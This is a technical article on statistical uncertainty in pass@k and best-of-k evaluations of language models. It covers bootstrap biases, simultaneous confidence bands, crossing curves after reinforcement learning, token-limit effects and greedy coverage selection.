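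They then ran real models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The Bayesian ranking reached a τ above 0.9 within ten trials on all four. For a group of 11 models, it took an average of 44 trials to settle on the final ranking on HMMT'25, compared with about 70 for the best pass@k ranking. On BrUMO'25, the averages were 27 and about 49. On AIME'25, some resampled rankings had not settled after all 80 trials, even with the Bayesian method. When Hariri and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the AIME'25 scores, 20 models shared only 11 distinct ranks.

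These experiments are weaker evidence against pass@k than the paper's title suggests. The reference ranking for the real models was based on average success rate over all 80 trials. Pass@8 measures something else and can correctly rank the models differently. Its slower convergence to the reference ranking reflects the greater noise of pass@k, but some of the disagreement may be a real difference in ranking. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior and the same number of trials per item, their Bayesian ranking is identical to the ranking by plain average, which is pass@1. The Bayesian method therefore adds the interval but does not cause the faster convergence.

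That interval can be badly wrong on hard benchmarks. A uniform prior on every item assumes that the average success rate is probably near 50%, and this assumption gets very strong with many items. For example, with eight attempts at each of 164 items with p = 0.01, the Bayesian score is about 10.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9.4% to 12.2%, although the true average is 1%. The uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues recommend avoids this problem because it applies to the overall accuracy rather than to each item.

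The prior matters even more for pass@k. If an item fails all 100 attempts, a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 will succeed. Few evaluators would believe this about every unsolved item in a benchmark.

The hierarchical model of Verine and colleagues avoids this because it gives an item with no successes a low estimate if most other items have very low rates. They find that explicitly including a group of items with a success rate of zero can also help. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* fits a mixture of beta distributions, which can represent several groups of easier and harder items. Its intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so with few items they again depend on the normal approximation.

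## Resampling a fixed pool of samples

The variance formulas depend on unknown true success rates, so many evaluators instead resample the pool repeatedly, recompute the score each time, and plot the spread as error bars or a shaded band. Resampling attempts simulates running the model again on the same items, while resampling items simulates choosing a different benchmark.

*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) explains the choice of what to resample through the example of students in schools. An analyst can redraw whole schools, students within each school, or both. Redrawing only the students makes sense if the schools are fixed. In a success matrix, the items correspond to schools and the attempts to students.

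### Attempts without replacement

The analyst randomly picks K of the n attempts without replacement, counts the items they solve, and repeats this several hundred times. In a HumanEval evaluation, the analyst makes a separate draw for each item. If the columns are whole programs, like A, B and C in the six-item example, the analyst must use the same K programs for every item.

Every set of K attempts is equally likely to be drawn, so the average over many draws approaches the average over all sets, which is the unbiased estimate. The formula gives this estimate exactly, so simulating it only adds noise. With 500 draws, the standard error of the simulated average is about 1/22 of the standard deviation between draws.

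The spread is harder to interpret. With programs A, B and C, the standard deviation is 0.47 items at K = 1 and K = 2, but zero at K = 3, because every draw contains the same three programs and gives six items. The model's score is still uncertain, since three new programs from the same model might solve only four.

At small K, the spread is too large instead. It shows how much a score based on only K attempts would vary, but the unbiased estimate removes that variation by averaging over all the subsets. If an item's true pass@k is θ, the result of k fresh attempts has variance θ(1 − θ). By the law of total variance, this equals the variance of the estimate from pool to pool plus the average variance between subsets of one pool. Drawing without replacement measures only the variance between subsets, which is not part of the estimate's error.

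The table compares the two for 164 items with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts each, in percentage points.

| k | Typical spread between subsets | True standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.8 |

The error bars shrink to nothing just as the estimate becomes least reliable.

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) includes bars of this kind. The researchers trained a model to write programs for a difficult selection problem and compared it with many samples from the untrained model. The untrained model wrote 64 programs for each of 1,000 test problems. For k = 1, 2, 4, ..., 64, the researchers drew 500 subsets of k programs without replacement and recorded how often at least one program found a valid solution and how good the best solution was.

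They call the procedure a bootstrap and describe the bars as the statistical uncertainty of the average score, which they say is small because there are 1,000 problems. But at k = 64 all 500 draws are identical, so the bar would have zero length even with ten problems. Their repeated runs show that the uncertainty is not zero. Over three random seeds, with 1,000 test problems each, the share of problems solved with 64 programs averaged 85.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. At smaller k, the bars show how much the result would vary if they had run only k of the 64 attempts on each problem.

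*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) also draws subsets without replacement, but avoids this confusion by labeling the result "conditional variation" and keeping it separate from its confidence intervals.

### Attempts with replacement

The ordinary bootstrap repeatedly draws n attempts with replacement from the pool of n and recomputes the estimate each time. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these estimates often serve as a 95% interval, called a percentile interval.

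*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resamples the attempts within each task but not the tasks themselves, because all its experiments use the same tasks. That is the right aim for a fixed benchmark, where only the attempts vary, but pass@k estimates from such resamples are too low on average. The paper uses the bootstrap to estimate the average score as well as its variance, so the reported score can also be too low.

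With programs A, B and C, there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three programs with replacement.

| Programs in the resample | Number of ways | Items solved |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 4 |
| B only | 1 | 3 |
| C only | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 6 | 5 |
| A and C | 6 | 5 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 6 |

The scores of the 27 resamples total 142, so the average is 142/27 = 5.26 items. The observed score, which is also the unbiased estimate at K = 3, is 6. Fifteen of the resamples score below 6 and none scores above it.

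The average of 5.26 is the plug-in estimate. Four items with two successes each contribute 1 − (1/3)³ = 26/27 per item, and two items with one success each contribute 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27 per item. The total is 142/27, or about 5.26.

Averaged over bootstrap resamples, the unbiased estimator exactly equals the plug-in estimate at every budget k. The bootstrap samples from the pool as if it were the model, so an item with c correct samples out of n has a success rate of c/n in the resamples. The unbiased estimator is right on average for any success rate, so its average over the resamples is 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is the plug-in estimate. This is never higher than the unbiased estimate from the same pool.

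When n attempts are drawn with replacement from a pool of n, the resample misses any particular attempt with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 30% for a pool of three and about 37% for a large pool. An item that only one attempt in a large pool solved is therefore unsolved in about 37% of resamples. A resample of 100 attempts from a pool of 100 contains only about 63 different ones, so its score at K = 100 is roughly the score expected from 63 attempts.

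The shift can be larger than the width of the band. For 164 items with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts each, the true pass@100 is 63.4%. The resamples average about 47%, and a typical 95% band runs from 42% to 52%. That band excludes the true value and almost any score the evaluator is likely to have observed. Even with 500 attempts per item, the band is 3.6 percentage points too low on average, while the standard error of the estimate is 1.4 points.

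### Items that were never solved

The band is also too narrow, for the same reason that putting c/n into the variance formula understates the error. If all n attempts at an item failed, or all succeeded, every draw from its row contains identical values. The item then adds nothing to the spread, whether the analyst draws with or without replacement and whatever the size of the draw.

A resample can contain only successes that are already in the pool, and it may miss some of them. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) noticed this in their results in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They studied nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square, in which a program searches for the best possible value. The methods they compared included ShinkaEvolve, which repeatedly asks language models to improve earlier programs, and a much simpler method that draws 2,000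 independent programs from a single model and keeps the best.

For each dollar budget, Gideoni and colleagues took the best value that ShinkaEvolve reached and counted how many of the 2,000 programs matched or beat it. The pass@k formula then gave the chance that k random programs would include at least one of these. To get 95% intervals, they resampled the programs with replacement, applied the formula to each resample and took percentiles of the results, which they call "bootstrapping over the bootstrap".

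Suppose only one of the 2,000 programs matched ShinkaEvolve and the budget allows 500 programs. The formula gives a 25% chance of success. Applied to resamples of 2,000 programs, it gives an average of 22% and a 95% interval from 0% to 58%. The lower end is zero because 37% of resamples contain no successful program. It would still be zero if the pool had two or three successful programs, because 14% or 5% of resamples, respectively, would contain none.

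Gideoni and colleagues warn that their intervals are "likely overly negative", since resampling the pool can produce worse results than the original draw but not better ones. They are right about the direction, but the intervals also leave out much of the uncertainty about which method is better. The intervals cover only the chance involved in drawing the 2,000 programs and treat ShinkaEvolve's score as fixed, although it comes from a single run per problem.

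The paper's other simple method shows each new program some of the earlier ones, so its programs are not independent. The researchers therefore resampled its six complete trials instead of its 1,200 programs. This accounts for the dependence, but six trials are few to resample from. If only one trial succeeded, it would be missing from about a third of the resamples.

### What recentering and smaller samples can repair

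An analyst can correct the center of a bootstrap band by shifting the whole band up by the unbiased estimate minus the plug-in estimate. In the three-program example, the shift is 6 − 5.26 = 0.74 items. This moves the percentile interval from [3, 6] to [3.74, 6.74], which the analyst has to cut off at 6 because there are only six items.

The correction must apply to the band, not the score, because the score is already an unbiased estimate. Textbook bias correction adjusts the observed score by its difference from the average of the resamples, which here would give 6.74 solved items out of six. That method suits biased estimates, such as the plug-in estimate.

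Drawing smaller samples without replacement can correct both the center and the typical width of the band, whereas moving the band doesn't change its width. The analyst draws m of the n attempts, calculates the unbiased estimate at k from those m, and repeats. These estimates average to the estimate from the full pool. Multiplying their variance by m/(n − m) adjusts for the smaller sample size and the overlap between samples. If m is half of n, the factor is 1 and no adjustment is needed.

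At k = 1 the resulting variance is correct on average, and at larger k it is somewhat too large. For 164 items with p = 0.01, 400 attempts each and k = 100, samples of 200 attempts give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with a true value of 1.5. Items with no successes still contribute nothing to the variance, but on average the other items contribute enough extra to make up for them.

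However, k cannot exceed m. If each sample contains half the pool, a pool of 64 programs would support such error bars only up to k = 32. Smaller samples *with* replacement do not solve the problem, because their estimates still average to the plug-in estimate.

Statisticians have long used smaller samples where the ordinary bootstrap fails. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022) describes several versions and rescales the standard error to account for the sample size. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) addresses a related problem with FID, a measure of generated image quality that tends to come out worse when calculated from fewer images. It uses samples of 15,823 images to get about 10,000 different images in each bootstrap sample, since about 63.2% of the images in a full-size resample are different. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants resamples with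 about 100 different attempts needs a pool of about 158.

No kind of resampling gives a useful interval for a single item with no successes. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for individual tasks. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) tests another remedy for grouped data, adding one imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling. Adding one success and one failure to every item of a benchmark would greatly overstate scores on hard benchmarks, because it has the same effect as the uniform prior on each item.

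### Resampling items

To resample items, the analyst draws M items with replacement from the original M and keeps all n results for each item drawn. The resample's score is the average of the items' unbiased estimates. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use long-term memories, also keeps each prompt's responses together because responses to the same prompt are likely to fail for similar reasons.

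The resamples average to the observed unbiased estimate, so they aren't shifted downward. Their spread accounts for both the choice of items and the noise from the attempts, as do error bars calculated from the spread of the items' scores.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran an unchanged agent twice on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The average difference in success was 0.00 percentage points, but resampling the tasks gave a 95% interval of −6.98 to +7.27. If nothing about the agent or its environment changed between the runs, the true difference was zero on every task, so the interval's whole width came from random variation between attempts at the same task.

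Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used item resampling to track a model during reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew 320 attempts at each of 150 problems and resampled the problems 2,000 times. The table shows their results for two stages of training, with 95% intervals.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 |
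|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% (4.0% to 6.2%) | 50.0% (43.1% to 57.9%) |
| 275 | 28.5% (21.7% to 35.1%) | 37.6% (30.3% to 45.3%) |

These intervals estimate how well the model at each step would do on Countdown problems of the same kind. Most of their width at k = 64 comes from the choice of problems. Because n is five times k, random variation between attempts would account for less than a fifth of the variance at step 50, even if every problem had the success rate that maximizes this variation. The intervals do not account for differences between training runs.

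The two pass@64 intervals overlap slightly, but this is weak evidence against a real decline. Both models attempted the same 150 problems, and much of the uncertainty in each score comes from how hard those problems happened to be. Zhou and Li found 33 problems that the model solved at least once at step 50 but never at step 275, and none that it solved at step 275 but never at step 50. Computing an interval for the difference in scores, using the same resampled problems for both models, would account for the shared problems.

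*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) draws bands only on comparisons between ways of dividing K attempts among different temperatures. It resamples the questions and plots the ratio of each score to that of a common baseline. A difficult set of questions lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out in the ratio.

Resampling items can also understate uncertainty. In the three-program example, every item has at least one success, so at K = 3 every resample of items scores six out of six and the spread is zero. A Wilson interval would at least allow for unsolved items elsewhere in the population.

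In the same example, each program runs on all six items, which causes a second problem. Resampling items always keeps the same three programs, so it cannot show what three new ones would do. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples the rows and columns of such tables separately and keeps the entries where the chosen rows and columns meet. But for pass@k, resampling the columns with replacement again lowers the average to the plug-in estimate.

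### Resampling items and then attempts

The two-stage bootstrap draws M items with replacement, then draws n attempts with replacement within each chosen item. It seems the most complete method because it simulates both sources of uncertainty, the choice of items and the sampling of attempts. D'Oro and colleagues use a version of it for agents that operate phone apps. They correctly argue that resampling only the attempts ignores differences in difficulty between tasks.

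But resampling the items alone already includes the attempt noise, so the second stage counts it again. In the earlier notation, where V_items is the variance between items and V_attempts is the variance from attempts, the two-stage variance is roughly (V_items + 2V_attempts)/M instead of (V_items + V_attempts)/M. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each item has ten attempts, the two-stage variance at k = 1 is about 15% too large and the standard error about 7% too large. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) uses the law of total variance to show that a two-level bootstrap can also produce excess variation in error rates.

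The second stage makes the interval slightly too wide, which does little harm, but for k of 2 or more it also lowers the center. The Codex paper's table of eight HumanEval problems shows both effects. Each problem has eight attempts, and the entries below are the average number of problems solved, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the last three rows, the analyst calculates the unbiased estimate from resamples of eight attempts per problem.

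| What the analyst redraws | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| k attempts without replacement | 3.79 (0.84) | 5.00 (0) |
| Attempts with replacement | 3.37 (0.58) | 4.24 (0.72) |
| Items | 3.79 (1.14) | 5.00 (1.37) |
| Items, then attempts | 3.37 (1.19) | 4.24 (1.41) |

At k = 8, the two-stage method lowers the average by 0.76 problems and adds only 0.04 to the standard deviation. Resampling only the items is therefore simpler and better for generalizing to a wider population of problems. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) recommends the same for a measure of similarity within groups, because drawing the same observation twice makes a group look more uniform than it is.

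Resampling does not shift the center of the distribution for plain success rates, because the plug-in and unbiased estimates agree at k = 1. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* measures the accuracy of six reasoning models with 10,000 two-stage resamples, drawing questions first and then 16 responses to each. Its accuracy intervals should be centered correctly and, if anything, slightly too wide.

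With very few runs, a two-stage interval can be too narrow instead. *GraSP* (2026), which tests a way of combining an agent's skills, runs each method three times. Each of its 10,000 resamples draws three runs with replacement and then draws tasks within each run. One resample in nine is the same run three times, and on average the procedure captures only two-thirds of the variance between runs. Multiplying that part of the variance by 3/2 would correct the average, but an estimate from three runs would still be very uncertain, and drawing more resamples would not change that.

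## Confidence bands for a whole curve

Ordinary error bars apply to a single budget fixed in advance. But readers often use a curve to find where it flattens or crosses another curve, which means looking at every point before choosing one. They therefore need a band designed to contain the whole true curve. Two papers from 2026 show how to construct such bands for repeated-sampling curves.

### Pointwise intervals and simultaneous bands

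A 95% pointwise interval contains the true value at a single budget in 95% of repetitions. If the errors at 64 budgets were independent, all 64 intervals would contain their true values in only about 4% of repetitions. A 95% simultaneous band contains the true curve at every budget in 95% of repetitions.

The errors at different values of k are strongly correlated because every point on the curve comes from the same attempts. For a single item, the estimates at all budgets depend on the same success count c, so an unusually high c raises all of them. With p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the correlation is 0.93 between the estimates at k = 50 and k = 100, and above 0.999 between those at k = 99 and k = 100.

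A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the estimates are accurate. If one model's curve falls below another's at k = 60 by chance, it will probably stay below for many more budgets, so the long stretch is hardly stronger evidence of a real difference than a single point.

The correlation also means that a simultaneous band need not be very wide. For 128 budgets, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of budgets, would require 3.55 standard errors on each side. In one comparison by Yang, about 2.55 were enough, compared with 1.96 for a pointwise interval. The 128 budgets behaved roughly like five independent tests, and pointwise intervals would have missed the true curve at one or more budgets in about a fifth of repetitions.

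*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) lists conclusions that hold whenever a simultaneous band contains the true curve, however the reader picked the budget. A budget cannot be the best if its upper limit is below another budget's lower limit. The budget with the highest lower limit has a true score at most one full band width below the best. If one system's band lies entirely above another's at some budget, the first system is better there. With two 95% bands, this conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence, because either band could miss its true curve.

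*Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) presents an earlier method of this kind for tuning curves, which show the best score after trying k random choices of training settings, such as the learning rate. With 25 trials per model, a recurrent neural network appeared to overtake a simpler network in one sample, after 13 or 20 trials depending on the estimator, but never did in a second sample. The coverage of bootstrap intervals was close to the stated level at small k but fell sharply at larger k.

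Lourie and colleagues constructed a confidence band for the whole tuning curve instead of treating each budget separately. If one trial scores at most y with probability F(y), the best of k independent trials scores at most y with probability F(y)^k. A band that contains the whole function F can therefore be converted into a band for the curve.

The Clopper–Pearson interval for a single item's pass@k works the same way, because the item's whole curve depends only on p. A confidence band for a benchmark's curve is harder to find because the curve depends on how success rates vary across items.

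### A band for the difference between two models

Yang's method compares a trained model with its base model on the same items. It uses the success counts from the existing pools and has five steps:

1. For each item i and budget k, calculate the unbiased pass@k estimate for both models. Subtract the base model's estimate from the trained model's to get the difference dᵢ(k).
2. Average these differences over the M items to get the curve D(k). At each budget, divide the standard deviation of the differences by √M to get the standard error s(k).
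3. Draw one random multiplier gᵢ per item from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Use the same multiplier at every budget to calculate a simulated error curve, E(k) = (1/M) Σ gᵢ[dᵢ(k) − D(k)].
4. Divide E(k) by s(k) at each budget and record the largest absolute value anywhere on the curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. If c is the 95th percentile of the recorded values, the band is D(k) ± c × s(k).

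The same multiplier must apply to an item's differences at every budget, so that the simulated errors at neighboring budgets rise and fall together, as the real errors do. Separate multipliers would remove this correlation and make the band too wide. In a simulation with no true difference, a Bonferroni test with a nominal error rate of 5% gave a false alarm only 1.5% of the time. With a small real loss, it detected the loss in 11% of simulations, while the shared-multiplier test detected it in 22%.

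This procedure also avoids the downward shift caused by resampling attempts with replacement, because it never recalculates pass@k from a resampled pool. Its standard errors account for variation from both the choice of items and the randomness of the attempts, so the band applies to a wider population of similar items.

The guarantee is approximate and relies on having many items. In simulations with about 1,000 items, the 95% bands contained the whole true curve 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. These results do not show that the method would work on a contest with 30 problems.

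Yang counts a crossing as supported only if the band is entirely above zero at one budget and entirely below zero at a larger one. A separate one-sided test checks whether the trained model falls behind at any budget. A model that was worse everywhere could fail this test without any crossing.

The table shows the band for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,060 competition problems with 128 attempts per problem. The entries are percentage-point differences from its base model.

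| k | Difference | 95% simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.60 | +6.55 to +8.64 |
| 10 | +1.04 | +0.10 to +1.98 |
| 24 | −0.11 | −1.15 to +0.93 |
| 48 | −0.94 | −2.11 to +0.23 |
| 61 | −1.23 | −2.46 to −0.01 |
| 128 | −1.98 | −3.59 to −0.37 |

The estimated curve first drops below zero at k = 22. The whole band is above zero up to k = 10 and below zero from k = 61, so it supports a crossing and places the first true loss between k = 11 and k = 61. A pointwise interval would exclude zero sooner, at k = 48.

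### How well published crossings hold up

Crossings like this one are the main evidence for the claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. Yang tested nine public checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) on 1,000 mathematics problems, at token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. For six of the nine, the estimated curve fell below the base model's at some budget.

Only one checkpoint, a 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, met the crossing criterion. It was one of four tested checkpoints that Yue and colleagues had already analyzed. Its band fell below zero only from k = 114 onwards, and by less than 0.1 percentage points.

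Even that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, which is needed because one of several models may appear to show a loss by chance. With four tests, Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125 for an overall error rate of 5%. The 7-billion-parameter model's one-sided p-value was 0.017.

These results show that the evidence for the crossings was weak, but the crossings may still be real. ProRL, another 1.5-billion-parameter model, had a visible crossing at 16,000 tokens that did not meet the criterion. Yang's simulations suggest that a real crossing of that size would have met it only 14% of the time.

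A second experiment, which used the 1,060 competition problems from the table and a limit of 32,768 tokens, gave clearer results. The problems did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models had supported crossings. ProRL led its base model by 11.4 percentage points at k = 1 and trailed it by 2.1 points at k = 128, with the first loss between k = 12 and k = 63. Both models' losses remained significant after correction for testing four models in this experiment.

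The other two models had 7 billion parameters, and neither showed a supported loss. AceReason-Nemotron-7B was ahead of its base model at every budget up to 128. Skywork-OR1-7B was 3.7 points ahead at k = 1 and almost level at k = 128. Crossings therefore occur for some models after this kind of training, but not for all of them by k = 128.

### How token limits change the result

An answer that reaches the token limit before it is complete usually counts as wrong. If one model writes longer answers than the other, the limit lowers its score more. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

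| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None up to k = 64 |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible at k = 27, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Supported, first loss between k = 9 and k = 33 |

More than half of DeepScaleR's lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared when both models could generate more tokens. The lower limit had also hidden the base model's advantage at large k. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the middle row uses 256 attempts per problem and the others use 64, but the explanation is convincing because fewer answers were cut off at the higher limit.

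A token limit can also favor the base model. On 542 Python problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both had a higher pass@1 than their base model, with no supported loss at larger k. At 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the base model's, and both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

Raising the token limit does not always prevent unfinished answers. The small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78.4% of its answers at 8,000 tokens and 76.9% at 32,000. A model trained from it outperformed it at every budget tested, partly because it had learned to finish its answers.

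On the 1,060 competition problems, 7.8% of the base model's answers were still cut off at the limit, compared with 0.7% of DeepScaleR's. Yang therefore checked whether the crossing would hold if some of the base model's failed, cut-off answers had been correct. It remained supported when up to 83% of them were assumed correct. Above that, DeepScaleR's lead at small k was no longer clear, although it would have trailed by even more at large k.

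### Why more items help more than more attempts

The variance of the difference between two pass@k scores has the same two parts as the variance of a single score. More items therefore reduce both parts, while more attempts per item reduce only the attempt noise.

A crossing between two curves may depend on only a small share of the problems in a large evaluation, as the results at k = 128 show. Because k equals the number of attempts per problem, only problems solved by exactly one of the two models affect the difference. The base model solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR never solved, and DeepScaleR solved 12 that the base model never solved, so DeepScaleR's net loss is 21 problems out of 1,060.

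The standard error is about √(33 + 12) = 6.7 problems. Multiplying it by 2.55 gives a band from about 4 to 38 problems lost. More attempts would make the estimates for these 45 problems more precise, but they could not show how common such problems are elsewhere.

Yang simulated two ways to divide about a million attempts among problems, using results fitted to DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens. At a 1% significance level, the test detected the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per model on each problem, but only 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts per model on each.

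Detecting smaller losses requires far more problems. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, where the loss was 0.9 percentage points, the smallest design with an 80% chance of detecting it had 8,000 problems and 256 attempts per model. Yang recommends choosing enough attempts to cover the largest budget of interest and then putting the rest toward more problems. This advice assumes that suitable new problems are available and that the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the current list.

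### Guaranteed bands for best-of-k curves

Sarkar and Baichoo start with a different curve, best-of-k. The system generates k answers and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. The verifier might be another model or a count of passed tests. The curve shows how often the returned answer is correct, so it can fall as k grows if wrong answers sometimes get the highest scores. Pass@k instead counts a success if any of the k answers is correct.

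Results at neighboring budgets are closely related here too, because going from 63 answers to 64 changes the returned answer only if the 64th gets the highest score, which happens with probability at most 1/64.

Sarkar and Baichoo tested different bands on 185 collections of stored answers, with 100 answers per question. They drew from each collection as if it were the model, so they could calculate the exact curve and check whether a band contained it. A nominal 95% band from a bootstrap that resampled within each question failed to contain the exact curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%.

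That is only modestly worse than the roughly 46 misses expected from a band with exactly 95% coverage, and the bootstrap used only 199 resamples per run. Its lack of a guarantee for a finite number of attempts is a stronger objection, because an evaluator cannot know in advance how badly it will do on a new benchmark.

Guaranteeing a confidence band for the whole curve can take many more answers than estimating the curve. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, one run of 64 answers per question gives an unbiased estimate of every point on the curve, using 6,400 answers in total. A fixed design that guarantees 95% simultaneous coverage with a margin of ±1/32, or about 3.1 percentage points, takes 192,000. It uses 30 full runs per question and calculates a binomial interval at each budget, with a correction for the 64 budgets.

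Binomial intervals are too wide for a fixed list of questions because they ignore which question each result belongs to. This explains much of the band's extra width. In the stored collections, differences between questions typically accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in correctness at k = 64.

Sarkar and Baichoo's "paired audit" tests every question twice, with a fresh run each time. If the returned answer is correct with probability p, the two results disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one result. Counting disagreements therefore measures the noise within questions without estimating how hard each question is.

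The audit updates its band after every pair of visits. Once the interval at a budget is narrow enough, that budget needs no more data, and later runs can be shorter unless a larger budget still needs data. The calculation accounts for these repeated checks, so the band remains valid if the audit stops early.

On the MMLU-Pro questions, the audit used an average of 79,133 answers over three trials, 41% of the fixed design's total. At the price the researchers paid, this cut the cost from $4.61 to $1.91. On the 185 stored collections, it typically used 74% as many answers as the most sample-efficient of the three main competing methods for 64 budgets, and 53% as many for 1,024 budgets.

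How many answers the audit saves depends on the required precision. At ±1/16 and 64 budgets, it typically used 1.4 times as many answers as the competing method that used the fewest. The audit must visit every question twice with full-length runs before it can stop, which alone can take more answers than a simpler design.

### Extending the method to pass@k

The audit works for any measure that gives a yes-or-no result at every budget, as pass@k does, if separate runs on a question are independent. On the same 100 questions, the audit needed 60,467 answers for a pass@k band. A variant that applied the unbiased pass@k formula within each run needed 49,067.

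The verifier scored each answer by the model's own average log-probability per token. Accuracy rose from 73.6% with one answer to 76.7% with the best of 64, while pass@64 was 96.0%. The pass@64 band was at least 12.5 percentage points above the best-of-64 band in every trial, so the verifier often failed to pick a correct answer when one was available.

Sarkar and Baichoo also describe a simpler method for pass@k alone. Each run starts with a randomly chosen question and stops at the first correct answer or after K attempts. Pass@k is the probability that the first success comes within k attempts, so the whole curve is a cumulative distribution function, like the function F that Lourie and colleagues used.

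The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in the observed share solved by each k, for every k at once. With N independent runs, the band is that share plus or minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where δ is the permitted error rate. A 95% band of ±1/32 requires 1,889 runs. This number is the same for any K, although a larger K makes unsuccessful runs longer.

The audit's guarantee covers only the listed questions. To extend it to a population from which they were randomly drawn, Sarkar and Baichoo add √(ln(2K/α)/(2M)) to each side of the band, where K is the number of budgets, M is the number of questions and α is an additional error allowance. With 100 questions, 64 budgets and α = 0.05, this adds about 20 percentage points to each side. Reducing that to about 3.1 percentage points would take about 4,000 questions. The formula assumes the worst possible variation between questions. Yang's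 method instead estimates the variation from the data, which can give a much narrower but approximate band.

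## The greedy curve within a pool

The bands so far describe attempts that a model generates at random. Someone who already has a pool of finished programs may instead want to know which few to keep. The greedy curve shows how many items a greedy selection from the pool solves as it grows. This curve can fall below the best selection of the same size, and even below the average for random selections, so it is not an upper bound, although analysts often call it one.

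### The algorithm

This pseudocode computes the greedy curve for budgets up to K:

```
function greedy_curve(matrix, K):
    unsolved = all M items
    chosen = empty list
    curve = empty list
    repeat K times:
        for each attempt a not in chosen:
            gain(a) = number of items in unsolved that a solves
        best = attempt with the largest gain (earliest in the pool if tied)
        add best to chosen
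        remove the items that best solves from unsolved
        append M − (number of items in unsolved) to curve
    return chosen, curve
```

In the six-item example, program A solves items 1, 2, 4 and 5, B solves 1, 2 and 3, and C solves 4, 5 and 6. Greedy selection starts with A, which solves four items. B and C would then add one item each, so B comes next under the tie rule. C adds the last item, which makes the curve 4, 5, 6.

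The underlying task is called *maximum coverage*, which means choosing K sets from a collection so that their union is as large as possible. Here each set contains the items that one attempt solves. The task is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds the best choice quickly for every large pool. The greedy algorithm needs 955 gain calculations to pick ten attempts from a pool of 100, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check about 17 trillion subsets.

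How ties are broken can change the result. If A had not solved item 5, each of the three programs would solve three items. Two programs would then solve five items if the selection started with A, and six if it started with B.

### How far greedy can fall short

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that K greedy choices solve at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K times as many items as the best set of K attempts.

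To see why, let T be the number of items that the best K attempts solve together, and g the number that greedy selection has solved so far. The best K attempts solve at least T − g of the items greedy selection hasn't solved, so at least one of them must solve (T − g)/K or more of those items. Greedy selection takes the attempt with the largest gain, so its next choice adds at least that many. Each choice therefore closes at least 1/K of the remaining gap, T − g. After K choices, the gap is at most T(1 − 1/K)^K.

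The proof uses two properties of coverage. Adding an attempt never reduces the number of solved items, and an attempt's gain never grows as the selection gets larger. Functions with the second property are called *submodular*.

A version that takes more computation tries every attempt as the first choice, continues greedily from each, and keeps the best result. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) proved in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* that this raises the guarantee, and that no algorithm limited to the same order of computation can guarantee more for submodular functions in general.

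| K | Greedy guarantee | Guarantee after trying every first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 68.8% |

As K grows, both columns approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. At K = 2, trying every first choice amounts to checking every pair.

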